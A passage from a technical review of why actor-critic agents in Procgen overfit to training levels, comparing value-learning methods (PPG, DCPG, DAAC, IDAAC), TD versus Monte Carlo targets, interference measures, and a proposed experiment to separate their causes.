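The measurements do not quite prove this. If value information rises while level-specific information stays the same, the features may have gained level-invariant information, or one level cue may have replaced another, as in the example with four Ninja levels. Such a swap probably would not improve scores on new levels, so the higher scores favor Garcin and colleagues' reading. But better agents also visit different states, which can also change how much value information the features contain.

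Results with other training objectives also support this view. Training the actor's features to predict how the game changes from one step to the next tended to improve PPG, which has large auxiliary batches, but not PPO. Data augmentation, which alters the images at random, improved both. Garcin and colleagues suggest that what the encoder is trained to predict matters less than whether it learns things about that target that hold across levels. In the Procgen competition, one of the leading teams combined augmentation with PPG by shifting images and covering parts of them with colored patches during the auxiliary phase. The team had to leave a good share of the frames unaltered to keep the policy stable.

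### The delayed critic

*Rethinking Value Function Learning* goes further and keeps even the critic from training on small batches. Its algorithm, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), uses a single encoder for the actor and critic. In the policy phase, the policy learns from each new batch while a penalty holds the value predictions where they were. In the auxiliary phase, the value head and encoder learn from all 32 batches while a penalty holds the policy in place. The critic therefore lags behind the policy and predicts values that are too low early in training, but in most games it catches up by the end.

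DCPG averaged 149% of PPO's score on training levels and 185% on new ones, compared with 137% and 160% for PPG. About half of its advantage over PPG on new levels comes from one game, BigFish, where DCPG scored 23.1, PPG 16.4 and PPO 3.4. The ranking may also depend on the implementation. When Garcin and colleagues reimplemented both algorithms, their PPG scored about 10% higher on new levels than the original, and their DCPG scored about 10% lower than the published results. These differences are enough to remove DCPG's advantage.

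Part of the gain seems to come from better features. In one variant, a second value network with its own encoder was trained as in PPG and supplied all the advantages, so the delayed critic could affect the policy only through the shared encoder. This agent averaged 174% on new levels, 14 points above PPG. Its auxiliary phase used as much experience as PPG's, so more varied data cannot explain those 14 points. Unlike in PPG, the policy's encoder had to preserve its value predictions between auxiliary phases and learned from targets built on those older predictions. Steadier value learning is at least as good an explanation, and it fits the view that changing targets cause the harm.

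The experimenters' own case rests on a measure called stiffness. For two states, it is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of their value losses:

$$\text{stiffness}(s,s') = \frac{\nabla L(s)\cdot\nabla L(s')}{\|\nabla L(s)\|\,\|\nabla L(s')\|}, \qquad L(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(s) - V^{targ}(s)\right)^2.$$

Stiffness between two states is positive when a small update that reduces the error at one also reduces it at the other, and negative when the update makes the other prediction worse. The researchers trained PPG agents for 8 million steps on sets of 1 to 200 levels, and in most games average stiffness fell as the number of levels grew. They take the drop as a sign of memorization, since more levels leave fewer samples for each. In 12 of the 16 games, DCPG's critic was stiffer than PPG's at every number of levels.

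But stiffness depends on the signs of the errors as well as on the features. The gradient of $L(s)$ is the prediction error times $\nabla V(s)$, so the formula reduces to the cosine between $\nabla V(s)$ and $\nabla V(s')$, with its sign reversed if one prediction is too high and the other too low. If that cosine is usually positive, a critic whose predictions are nearly all too low will be stiffer than one with the same features but errors of mixed sign. DCPG's critic starts out with predictions that are nearly all too low, so its higher stiffness is weak evidence that it memorizes less.

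In a simpler experiment in the same paper, lowering the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 improved PPG's average scores on both training and new levels by about 10 percentage points. In the Ninja example, this change lowers the values of the two opening screens to about 8.9 and 7.8 points, which widens the gap between them from 0.25 to about 1.1. If differences in length were the main source of harm, a lower discount factor should have made generalization worse in games like Ninja. The average across all games can hide such an effect, and in games with frequent rewards a lower discount factor makes values depend less on the unseen remainder of the level. Even so, the result is some evidence against an explanation based on length alone.

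### Levels as samples

"More varied data" can mean more episodes or more levels. PPG puts more episodes into each auxiliary phase, but they still come from the same 200 levels. Bertran and colleagues explain why reusing the same levels limits what the extra episodes can achieve.

Since a training level always responds to the same actions in the same way, they treat it as a single sample, which they call an instance. An agent can spend 125,000 steps trying different sequences of actions on one instance, but it still sees only one draw of the random choices that created the level. An instance therefore plays the same role as a single photograph in image classification.

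Bertran and colleagues prove that, for a policy fixed in advance, the average value over a random set of levels equals, in expectation, the value over all possible levels. This equality can fail once the agent adapts its policy to the set. In the full game, the current state determines the chances of what happens next, but in a finite set of levels, the history of the episode adds information because it narrows down which level the agent is in. If only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, an agent that remembers seeing them knows everything that follows. Making all the backgrounds identical would not remove this cue.

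Their remedy changes how the agent collects experience. They divided 500 CoinRun levels into subsets and gave each subset its own policy head and value head on top of a shared encoder. During training, the agent played all the levels using a consensus policy, which is the average of the subset policies. If a running jump is safe in only one subset, the other policy heads give it a low probability, so the agent seldom tries it.

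| CoinRun agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 500 levels | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| With a penalty on large weights | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| With the penalty and masked image patches | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| With a consensus policy | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The consensus policy reduced the gap from 2.27 to 1.31 points without additional training levels. An otherwise similar ensemble, in which each subset's own policy collected its data, did worse on new levels, so the way the agent gathered experience mattered. All the agents trained on 500 levels still fell well short of the one trained on unlimited levels.

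### Exploring more of each level

A trained agent sees only a narrow part of each level, because it keeps taking the route that works. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this problem with a small grid world in which the agent starts from a different place at test time. An agent that has settled on one good route has learned little about the rest of the grid, while one that kept exploring has useful values for squares it did not need in training. For larger games, the paper's method trains an ensemble of value predictors and steers the agent toward actions for which their predictions differ. The method performed well on Procgen even though the agent has no separate actor and chooses actions directly from its value predictions. Because such an agent depends on value learning, its success supports the view that better data can make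 value learning generalize.

In the grid world, exploration helps because the agent can visit the test states during training. The agent cannot visit unseen Procgen levels, but *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that exploration can still help there, because training on more states leads the network to learn better features. Its method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, and the agent starts its ordinary attempt at the level from wherever that period ends.

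Varied starting points should weaken some of the cues described earlier. If an agent can begin an attempt anywhere, a timer like the one in the Sonic levels can show the same reading at many different positions, and a memorized sequence of jumps fails. But a background that identifies the level does so from any starting point. Exploration should therefore do more to stop an agent from memorizing routes than from recognizing levels.

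### Why value remains specific to the level

Those who blame value targets can accept all these results and still argue that varied data only reduces the pressure to memorize. In the two-level Ninja example, learning each level's offset improves the critic's accuracy by the same amount whether the store holds two episodes per level or two thousand.

More episodes per level make the offsets easier to learn. Suppose an agent wins a level 70% of the time, with a discounted return of about 9.6 for a win and zero for a loss. With 1.6 episodes, the average return has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a critic that fits it closely is mostly fitting chance variation. With 52 episodes, the error is about 0.6, and the critic can learn how hard the level is. A larger store thus makes a network less likely to memorize single episodes but gives it a more accurate signal about each level, so the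 offsets become harder to memorize only when more levels are added.

Scores on individual games support this reply. The table gives average scores from *Rethinking Value Function Learning* on training levels and on new levels. The paper's PPO runs differ slightly from those of Raileanu and Fergus.

| Game | PPO: training / new | PPG: training / new | DCPG: training / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 11.0 / 3.4 | 24.1 / 16.4 | 32.8 / 23.1 |
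| StarPilot | 29.9 / 25.8 | 48.4 / 44.8 | 50.5 / 46.1 |
| Ninja | 7.8 / 5.7 | 9.8 / 6.7 | 9.6 / 6.3 |
| Heist | 7.6 / 2.6 | 7.4 / 2.8 | 8.6 / 3.3 |
| Maze | 9.3 / 5.3 | 9.5 / 5.3 | 9.6 / 5.7 |

PPG improved scores on new levels mostly in games where it also improved them on training levels. Its generalization gap was larger than PPO's in 12 of the 16 games, and DCPG's was larger in 10. The absolute gap understates how well a method generalizes when scores rise this much. In BigFish, PPG kept 68% of its training score on new levels, while PPO kept only 31%. But in Maze and Heist, where PPO's features identify the level especially well, training on value with 32 times as much data per phase barely changed the results.

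Two further findings suggest that value is more specific to the level than good behavior is. In Bertran and colleagues' ensemble, the policy heads for different subsets of levels had similar weights, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.92. The value heads differed more, which the experimenters had expected because levels can have different values even under the same policy. Garcin and colleagues tested an objective called MICo, which arranges an encoder's features to reflect differences in value between states. It raised the share of level information retained by the features of PPG's actor from 76% to 86%. Across algorithms, it generally lowered scores.

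## Is bootstrapping to blame, or any prediction of value?

Almost all the critics in the Procgen studies learned from partly bootstrapped targets, so their memorization could come from bootstrapping or from value prediction itself. To separate the two causes, researchers need to train critics on the same experience with and without bootstrapping.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, approached the question by comparing value learners with image classifiers. They measured the interference between states A and B as the inner product of the gradients of the loss $J$:

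$$\rho_{AB} = \nabla J(A)\cdot\nabla J(B) = \delta_A\,\delta_B\,\nabla V(A)\cdot\nabla V(B)$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction minus the target. Dividing $\rho_{AB}$ by the lengths of the two gradients gives the stiffness used in the delayed-critic study. For most comparisons, the study used only the last part, $\nabla V(A)\cdot\nabla V(B)$, which is the neural tangent kernel. It does not depend on the current errors and stayed more stable during training.

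### Images as levels

Bengio and colleagues turned image classification into a game so that they could compare classifiers with agents. The agent first sees the central 8-by-8-pixel patch of a small photograph or a picture of a house number. At each step, it can move this window in one of four directions, revealing more of the image, or name one of ten classes. The episode ends when the agent names the right class or after 20 steps. Each image serves as a level, so the agent trains on some images and is tested on others.

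Some agents used Q-learning, which predicts the value of each action and bootstraps from the highest predicted value at the next state. Others used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that predicts no values. Ordinary classifiers with the same network designs saw the whole image. The experimenters varied the networks' width and depth and the number of training images, from 20 to 50,000.

When the number of training images was fixed and large enough, Q-learning networks with less interference had larger generalization gaps. Classifiers showed the opposite correlation, and the REINFORCE agents mostly showed no strong correlation. Bengio and colleagues conclude that low interference is a sign of memorization in TD learning but often a sign of good generalization in classification. Part of this contrast may come from measuring interference as an inner product of gradients. Overfitted networks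 tend to have larger weights and therefore larger gradients, which can raise the inner product even if the network treats the two inputs no more alike.

Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on two ordinary regression problems, one using robot-arm data and the other Californian house prices. At a fixed amount of data, these networks only sometimes resembled the classifiers. When the researchers pooled results across all training-set and network sizes, the correlation was above 0.9 for classifiers and weakly negative for both regression and Q-learning. Regression involves no bootstrapping, so some of the difference between Q-learning and classification may come from predicting numbers instead of classes. The pooled results are weaker evidence than those at a fixed amount of data, because the amount of training data largely determines the gap. Still, the experiment included no agent that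 learned values from Monte Carlo returns, so it cannot show that bootstrapping is responsible.

### How far an update spreads in Atari games

A second set of experiments changed the target but kept the data the same. The networks learned from recordings of an expert agent playing the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Asterix* and *Seaquest*. After each update, Bengio and colleagues measured how much the one-step TD loss fell at states up to 30 steps before or after the one used for the update.

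Some networks had fixed targets: the observed return, the expert network's action values, or a one-step target (the reward plus the expert network's value at the next state). With these targets, an update tended to reduce the loss at neighboring states too, especially within ten steps. With ordinary Q-learning, the reduction was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance, and the loss at neighboring states rose slightly with two of the optimizers.

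The one-step target with the expert's values is the most informative case because it has the same form as a bootstrapped target, yet its updates spread almost exactly as they did with direct regression to the expert's values. Looking only one step ahead is therefore harmless if the value at the next state is already accurate. The problem appears when the network still has to learn that value, so the effect of bootstrapping is hard to separate from the effect of changing targets.

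The tenfold difference probably overstates the effect on the network, because the measured reduction depends on the size of the errors as well as on interference, and early bootstrapped errors can be tiny. In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that starts at zero has Monte Carlo errors of about 50 in both states but one-step errors of 1 and 0. Q-learning also has a problem that PPO's critic lacks. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), rewarding an action in one state also raises the predicted value of the same action in a similar next state. The maximum in the Q-learning target then tends to pick that inflated value.

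Another comparison is evidence against the idea that changing data causes weak interference. Updates spread further in agents that learned to play from scratch than in networks that learned from the expert's recordings, even after the same number of steps. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a new agent's narrow experience acts as a natural curriculum, in which the network first learns a few features and then extends them to new states.

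They also varied $\lambda$ on *Ms. Pac-Man*. As $\lambda$ approached 1, the gradients at neighboring states pointed in more similar directions, which they take as evidence that less bootstrapping means less memorization. But this measure, called stiffness, also depends on the signs of the errors. Returns from neighboring states in one episode contain nearly the same rewards, so if one return is above the critic's prediction, the other probably is too. Stiffness can therefore rise with $\lambda$ even if the features stay the same.

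The signs of the TD errors may themselves push a network toward memorization. Suppose there are no rewards and no discounting, and a critic predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for six successive states. Every prediction is below the next one, so an update that raises one prediction and its neighbors moves them all in the right direction. If the critic predicts 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the TD errors have the same average size, but their signs alternate. With strong interference, any update moves about half of the predictions the wrong way. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, networks with strong interference and frequent sign changes scored much worse than others. Bengio and colleagues' equations suggest that similar states with errors of opposite sign come to interfere less as training continues. In ordinary regression the conflict can disappear as the predictions converge, but they argue that it compounds in TD learning.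 This links bootstrapping to lookup-table behavior more directly than the order in which a table learns its values does. But the Atari experiments had no unseen levels, so they do not show whether this mechanism affects the generalization gap.

### Update rank in critics and actors

Lyle and colleagues studied the pattern of interference as well as its strength. They sampled transitions from an agent's experience, made a separate update on each one from the same starting weights, and recorded in a matrix how each update changed the predictions at all the sampled states. The update rank is the number of singular values of this matrix that exceed a tenth of the largest. It ranges from one for a critic with a single weight to full rank for a lookup table. Unlike a gradient inner product, the matrix includes the effects of the optimizer.

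On Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of Q-learning agents rose well above its initial value within 5 million frames. It stayed low when the agents received no reward. This agrees with Lyle and colleagues' theory, because without rewards there are no rough targets to fit. But a Monte Carlo critic would have nothing to fit either, because every return would be zero. The contrast therefore shows that learning values raises the rank, but not whether bootstrapping is responsible.

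The Procgen experiments compared PPO agents that had a shared encoder with DAAC agents, whose actor and critic are separate networks, all trained on only ten levels. In every game, DAAC's critic had a markedly higher rank early in training than the networks that received policy gradients, and in many games it stayed higher throughout. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, keeping value gradients out of the actor's encoder gave the actor a much lower rank early on. Any actors that overtook the separate critic did so later in training.

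The matrix ranks of actors and critics are not quite comparable. Each entry in a critic's matrix is a change in value, which can be positive or negative, while each entry in an actor's matrix is the size of the change in the action probabilities, which cannot be negative. If every update changed the output at every state by the same amount but in random directions, the critic's matrix would have a high rank, while the actor's entries would all be equal and its matrix would have rank one. Comparing one actor with another avoids this problem, so the lower rank of DAAC's actor is better evidence than the high rank of its critic. It indicates that value gradients affect how an encoder generalizes, but not which property of those gradients is responsible, because DAAC's critic also bootstraps.

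In an appendix to the same paper, Lyle and colleagues trained fresh networks on an Atari agent's stored experience, using several kinds of targets. A form of Q-learning that bootstraps tended to produce the highest update rank, and regression to the finished agent's action values produced a lower one. The rank was lowest when the targets were advantages, and these networks still played well. So removing bootstrapping appears to reduce the rank, and also removing each state's overall value appears to reduce it further. The evidence on bootstrapping is less clear because the Q-learning method also predicted the spread of possible returns.

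### Two levels that never mix

A high update rank does not mean that a critic recognizes levels, because a difference between whole levels is smooth over transitions. Lyle and colleagues do not apply their equations to several levels at once, but doing so suggests that the tendency to fit rough patterns first cannot by itself explain why critics recognize levels.

Take two copies of the example with states A and B, and call them level 1 and level 2. In each level, the agent switches state with probability 0.9, and it never crosses into the other level. A visit to A pays 1 point in level 1 and 0.6 in level 2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the true values average 50 in level 1 and 30 in level 2. With the states in the order $A_1, B_1, A_2, B_2$, the transition matrix is

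$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 & 0\\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 & 0.9\\ 0 & 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ is the difference between the levels' average values. It has eigenvalue 1 because the next state always belongs to the same level as the current one. TD therefore learns it at the slowest possible rate, $1 - \gamma = 0.01$, while it learns differences between A and B within a level at a rate of 1.79. The table shows what a critic that starts at zero has learned after $t$ units of training time.

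| Time | Gap between levels: TD | Gap between levels: Monte Carlo | A minus B in level 1: TD | A minus B in level 1: Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| True value | 20 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The same holds for any number of levels that never mix. The averages of 200 levels can differ in 199 independent ways, all with eigenvalue 1. At Procgen's usual discount factor of 0.999, one-step TD learns these differences at a rate of 0.001, TD(0.95) at about 0.02, and Monte Carlo at 1. If a critic memorized levels only because it learned their average values, it would memorize them much sooner with Monte Carlo targets.

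TD learning is slow to lose differences between levels, as well as slow to learn them. Lyle points out in the thesis that a TD learner picks up the structure of the environment even without reward, because the rough parts of its initial predictions disappear first. Suppose that neither level gives any reward and the initial predictions are 3 and 1 in level 1, and −2 and 0 in level 2. At $t = 5$, TD learning predicts 1.90 in both states of level 1 and −0.95 in both states of level 2. The critic's output now identifies the level perfectly, although every true value is zero. Monte Carlo learning would have brought all four predictions to within about 0.02 of zero by then.

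A theoretical result in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises a similar concern. When features are trained to predict values for a fixed set of reward signals, TD learning drives them, under idealized conditions, toward the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. If the agent never moves between 200 levels, the top 200 patterns only distinguish levels. An encoder with limited capacity could therefore represent the level before anything else, even though the critic learns the levels' values last. However, the theory gives every state its own adjustable features, so it does not account for how hard it is to recognize a level from an image.

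One-way levels behave differently again, because information about the reward at the end takes longer to reach the opening screen of a longer level. The opening values of the two Ninja levels should differ by 0.25. If a table of values starts at zero and the policy is fixed, one-step TD at $t = 37$ gives values of about 9.6 for the 24-step level and 0.2 for the 50-step level. With TD(0.95), the gap temporarily reaches about 2.5, and with Monte Carlo learning it never exceeds 0.25. Bootstrapping can therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in value between levels of different lengths. The cause is the slow spread of reward information, not a bias toward rough patterns, and the effect should be smaller in an agent whose policy and critic improve together.

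Early loss of interference could also cause a critic to memorize level values later. If rough early targets have trained the network to treat individual screens separately, then once differences between levels appear in its targets, the easiest way to fit them may be to adjust the prediction for each familiar screen. A network that still generalized between similar screens would be more likely to fit those differences using features that also help on new levels, such as the number of enemies in view. On this account, the value targets provide the information to memorize, and bootstrapping makes memorizing it easier. The update rank should then rise before the features start to identify the level, but none of the experiments so far tracked both.

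### Comparisons outside Procgen

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) studies stitching, which means combining pieces of experience to solve a task that the agent has never seen as a whole. The agents moved boxes to target positions on a grid. Temporal-difference critics did slightly better than Monte Carlo critics on unfamiliar tasks. If bootstrapping generally harmed generalization, the Monte Carlo critics should have done better.

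In one experiment, the agents practiced moving two boxes while a third was already in place, then had to move all three. A TD version of Q-learning had almost no generalization gap, and most of the Monte Carlo methods had fairly small ones. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of Q-learning, which performed poorly, probably because it explored badly.

In a harder experiment, the agents practiced moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and were then tested on diagonally opposite ones. With one box, TD-based Q-learning was nearly perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods had large gaps. With four boxes, even the TD agent failed every test. In the three-box task, a larger critic narrowed the gap for both TD and Monte Carlo learning, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice between the two.

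These results count against the idea that bootstrapping always makes a network generalize worse, but they provide little evidence about memorization of levels. The agents saw random arrangements of boxes throughout 500 million steps, rather than a small set of levels they could learn individually. The input was also a complete description of the grid, with no scenery and nothing off screen.

Networks can also generalize badly without bootstrapping. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, trained networks on the best solutions to small planning problems, such as stacking blocks or loading a ferry, and tested them on larger ones. The training targets were the exact costs of reaching the goal. Networks that predicted a cost for each action fitted the training data well but generalized poorly. With one network design, they handled stacking problems with up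 to 5 objects, while networks that predicted a single cost per state handled up to 52.

The action-based networks failed because the solutions provided targets only for the actions the planner had taken. The networks often predicted nearly the same cost for all the other actions, a problem unrelated to recognizing training problems. When Müller and colleagues added a penalty that forced the untaken actions to have higher costs, the action-based networks reached 54 or 55 objects and outperformed the state-based ones in most tests.

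The state-based networks are more relevant here because they learned only to predict value, from fixed targets. On the ferry problems, they trained on at most 25 objects and still worked with 100, the largest number tested. Value prediction can evidently generalize far beyond its training set when the input contains everything that determines the value. The opening screens in Ninja lack some of that information. The planning results therefore fit the view that memorization comes from what particular value targets require, and they rule out the stronger claim that predicting value always leads to memorization.

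Bootstrapping can even teach a network something that observed returns would not. In one task that Li and colleagues analyze, the agent explores at random and only the final stage pays a reward. At every earlier stage, the expected return under random play is one half, whatever the agent sees or does. Monte Carlo returns therefore contain no information about which early action is better, whereas bootstrapped targets do contain it because they use the highest predicted action value at the next stage.

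Their proof also measures how much the hidden features contribute. With observations of $d$ numbers, the first informative update of the whole network captures $2(d+1)$ times as much of the relevant pattern as an update of the output layer alone, or 22 times as much at $d = 10$. However, the setting gives each stage its own small critic and uses newly collected episodes for every update. The critics have no fixed set of levels to memorize, so the result does not show that bootstrapping builds good features when training repeats the same 200 levels thousands of times.

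The noise in Monte Carlo targets can also matter in practice. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared Monte Carlo and TD learning for predicting whether a simulated robot would succeed at its task. Monte Carlo learning gave every moment of an attempt the same target, success or failure. TD learning's predictions were much more consistent over time and about as good at telling successful attempts from failed ones. A critic that fits individual outcomes too closely is also memorizing, so switching from TD to Monte Carlo targets could replace one kind of memorization with another.

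### Predicting value by classification

If regression and Q-learning share some of their problems, changing the loss might help even with bootstrapped targets. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) trained critics to classify values instead of predicting a single number. They divided the range of possible values into bins and turned each target into probabilities over them. With bins one point apart, for example, a target of 9.76 becomes 24% for the bin at 9 and 76% for the bin at 10. The network learns these probabilities with the usual classification loss, and its predicted value is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probabilities it predicts. The version that worked best spreads each target over about six neighboring bins.

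This method improved performance by about 30% in large networks that each learned one Atari game, and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 in networks that learned several. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that classification has since become common in critics that learn from stored experience. But none of the main results in *Stop Regressing* compares performance on training levels with performance on unseen ones, so they do not show that the method reduces a generalization gap.

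There are two reasons to doubt that classification would stop critics from recognizing levels. First, the opening value of the longer Ninja level, 9.51, becomes 49% for the bin at 9 and 51% for the bin at 10. These probabilities still differ from those of the shorter level, so identifying the level still lowers the training loss. Second, Lyle and colleagues found lookup-table behavior in C51, an earlier agent that predicts probabilities over value bins. If classification does help on new levels, it more likely does so by reducing the harm from noisy or changing targets than by removing the incentive to identify levels.

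### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would give different value targets to otherwise identical networks that learn from the same experience. None of the studies above did this with a limited set of training levels and a test on new ones. It could work as follows:

1. Train a PPO agent on 200 Procgen levels, freeze its policy, and record many episodes on those levels, including the action probabilities.
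2. Create several networks with the same initial weights. Each has a shared encoder, a policy head and a value head.
3. Train all of them on the same batches in the same order. Every policy head learns to reproduce the recorded action probabilities.
4. Vary only the value targets. One network learns from Monte Carlo returns, one from its own one-step TD targets, and one from frozen estimates of the true values. Another gets no value training.
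5. Measure how well a classifier can identify the level from each encoder's features, and how well each policy plays on new levels.

The frozen estimates should come from averaging the returns of many rollouts from the same state, because a trained critic's predictions would include its errors. The test in the last step should leave out the training levels, as Garcin and colleagues do.

If value targets are the cause, all three networks trained on them should identify levels better and play worse on new ones than the network trained without them. If bootstrapping is the cause, only the TD network should. Since the policy is frozen, neither the Monte Carlo targets nor the frozen targets drift during training, so a difference between those two networks would point to noise.

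If only the TD network were harmed, the cause could be either that its targets changed or that they were rough. To distinguish these, another network could learn from the frozen values multiplied by a factor that rises gradually from zero to one. Its targets would change throughout training but always have the right shape. If it generalized as badly as the TD network, change alone would be enough to explain the harm.

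The experimenters would also have to compare the critics at equal accuracy, not just after equal numbers of updates. A TD critic that has not yet learned the differences between levels might carry less level-specific information simply because it is less accurate. They should measure each critic's accuracy against the returns that the frozen policy actually obtains. A TD critic's fit to its own targets does not show how accurate it is, because those targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions and so can be easy to fit and still be wrong. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a critic, trained at $\lambda = 0.99$, that soon explained nearly all the variation in its bootstrapped targets while policy training remained unstable.

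The two measurements in the last step might show that value training makes levels easier to identify but doesn't change scores on new levels. The policy head would then probably not be using the extra information, and the choice of value target would matter little for generalization.

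## Does keeping value gradients out of the policy network remove level cues?

If value learning puts level cues into a shared encoder, giving the actor and the critic separate networks should keep those cues out of the policy, because value gradients then train only the critic's encoder. The critic still affects the actor through the advantages that train the policy, which are computed using the critic's predictions.

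### Why separate networks first seemed to fail

In an appendix to their Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) paper, Cobbe and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that used separate policy and value networks. They concluded that sharing parameters between the two is critical in Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus, describing the same result, say that in many games the agent with separate networks showed no sign of progress even on its training levels.

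The usual explanation is that the policy's gradients are too sparse and noisy to train an encoder without value prediction. In Maze, for example, the only reward comes at the end, so early in training most advantage estimates are small or mostly noise.

A later result suggests that much of the problem was the training schedule. Garcin and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with separate networks and no replacement for the value gradients. It scored higher than shared PPO on both training and new levels. They trained the actor for one pass over each batch and the critic for nine, whereas a shared network has to use the same number of passes for both, usually three. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that one pass is close to the best setting for the policy, and that PPO does badly with few passes because its critic is undertrained. If the separate networks in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments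 kept the standard schedule, the actor was getting too many passes and the critic too few.

### Training the policy network on advantages

Raileanu and Fergus took the failure as a sign that the policy network needs some other dense training signal. Their agent, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), has a value network with weights $\phi$ and a policy network with weights $\theta$. The policy network has a second head that predicts the advantage of the action taken. The policy network maximizes

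$$J_{DAAC}(\theta) = L^{CLIP} + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a L_A, \qquad L_A = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{A}_t - A_\theta(s_t,a_t))^2\big].$$

Here $S_\pi$ is the exploration bonus and $\hat{A}_t$ is the usual advantage estimate, computed from the value network's predictions. The value network separately minimizes

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\right)^2\right].$$

The paper defines $\hat{V}_t$ as the discounted reward collected over the rest of the episode, which would make it a Monte Carlo target. But the agent updates after every 256 steps, when many episodes are still running, so at least some targets must use the network's predictions. After searching over settings, Raileanu and Fergus chose $\alpha_a = 0.25$, one pass per batch for the policy network, and nine for the value network.

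The two opening screens in Ninja show why the advantage might be a better target than the value. Suppose an agent that otherwise plays perfectly waits for one step, and nothing else on the screen moves. It is then in the same state one step later, so

$$A(s,\text{wait}) = \gamma V(s) - V(s) = -(1-\gamma)V(s).$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, the advantage of waiting is −0.00976 in the 24-step level and −0.00951 in the 50-step level. The values of the two screens differ by 0.25, but the advantages of waiting differ by only 0.00025. The advantage of moving right is zero in both. Learning how long a level is would therefore barely improve a network's advantage predictions.

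Even without value gradients, the policy network can still gain from recognizing the level. If a running jump ends in an unseen pit in one level and on solid ground in another, the advantage of jumping differs by nearly 10 points. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps generalization.

### An adversary that predicts the order of observations

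Their second agent, Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC), also penalizes the policy's encoder for representing progress through an episode. A small extra network, the discriminator $D$, receives the features $f_i$ and $f_j$ of two observations from the same episode and outputs the probability that the first one came earlier. If $s_i$ did come before $s_j$, the discriminator minimizes

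$$L_D(\psi) = -\log D_\psi(f_i, f_j) - \log\left[1 - D_\psi(f_j, f_i)\right].$$

(The published formula has the pair in the same order in both terms. A discriminator could minimize that by always answering one half, so the second term is presumably meant to reverse the pair, as it does here.) The encoder minimizes a different loss,

$$L_E(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D_\psi(f_i, f_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left[1 - D_\psi(f_i, f_j)\right],$$

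which is smallest when the discriminator can do no better than guess. At $D = 0.5$ the loss is 0.69, and at $D = 0.9$ it is 1.20. The full objective is $J_{IDAAC} = J_{DAAC} - \alpha_i L_E$, with $\alpha_i = 0.001$ in the Procgen experiments. Each network's loss updates only that network, and the value network is free to keep track of time.

The adversarial loss discourages the encoder from recording features that change steadily over an episode, such as a timer reading or a background pattern that shifts along a Ninja level. A critic would use these cues to count the remaining steps. The loss doesn't penalize cues that stay the same for the whole level. A constant black background, for example, doesn't help the discriminator tell which of two frames came first, so the encoder can record its color without penalty. An encoder could identify all 200 training levels perfectly while the discriminator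 could only guess, so the loss doesn't guarantee the invariance implied by the agent's name.

The penalty can also apply to information the actor needs. In Heist, the number of keys the agent has collected rises during an episode and determines which doors it can open. The low weight of 0.001 presumably limits this harm, but it also limits how much the adversary can remove.

### Scores after 25 million steps

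Raileanu and Fergus trained all their agents on 200 levels in easy mode for 25 million steps, with ten runs per agent. The table gives average scores across the 16 games as a percentage of PPO's. UCB-DrAC, which trains on altered copies of the images, had the best previously published results.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
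| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG, which still trains its policy encoder on value, did best on the training levels, while the two agents that keep value gradients out of theirs did best on new levels. The adversary added only 1.4 points on new levels, with a standard deviation of about 6 between runs. The scores for individual games don't quite reproduce these averages and imply a gain of about 7 points, but about 60% of that gain comes from two games, Plunder and BigFish.

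The same two games account for DAAC's whole lead over PPG. In the other 14 games, both agents average about 130% of PPO's score on new levels. The comparison may also favor DAAC slightly, because Raileanu and Fergus tuned DAAC for this setup but took PPG's settings from a study that used 100 million steps.

| Game | PPO: training / new | PPG: training / new | DAAC: training / new | IDAAC: training / new |
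|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 19.9 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 17.8 | 21.8 / 18.5 |
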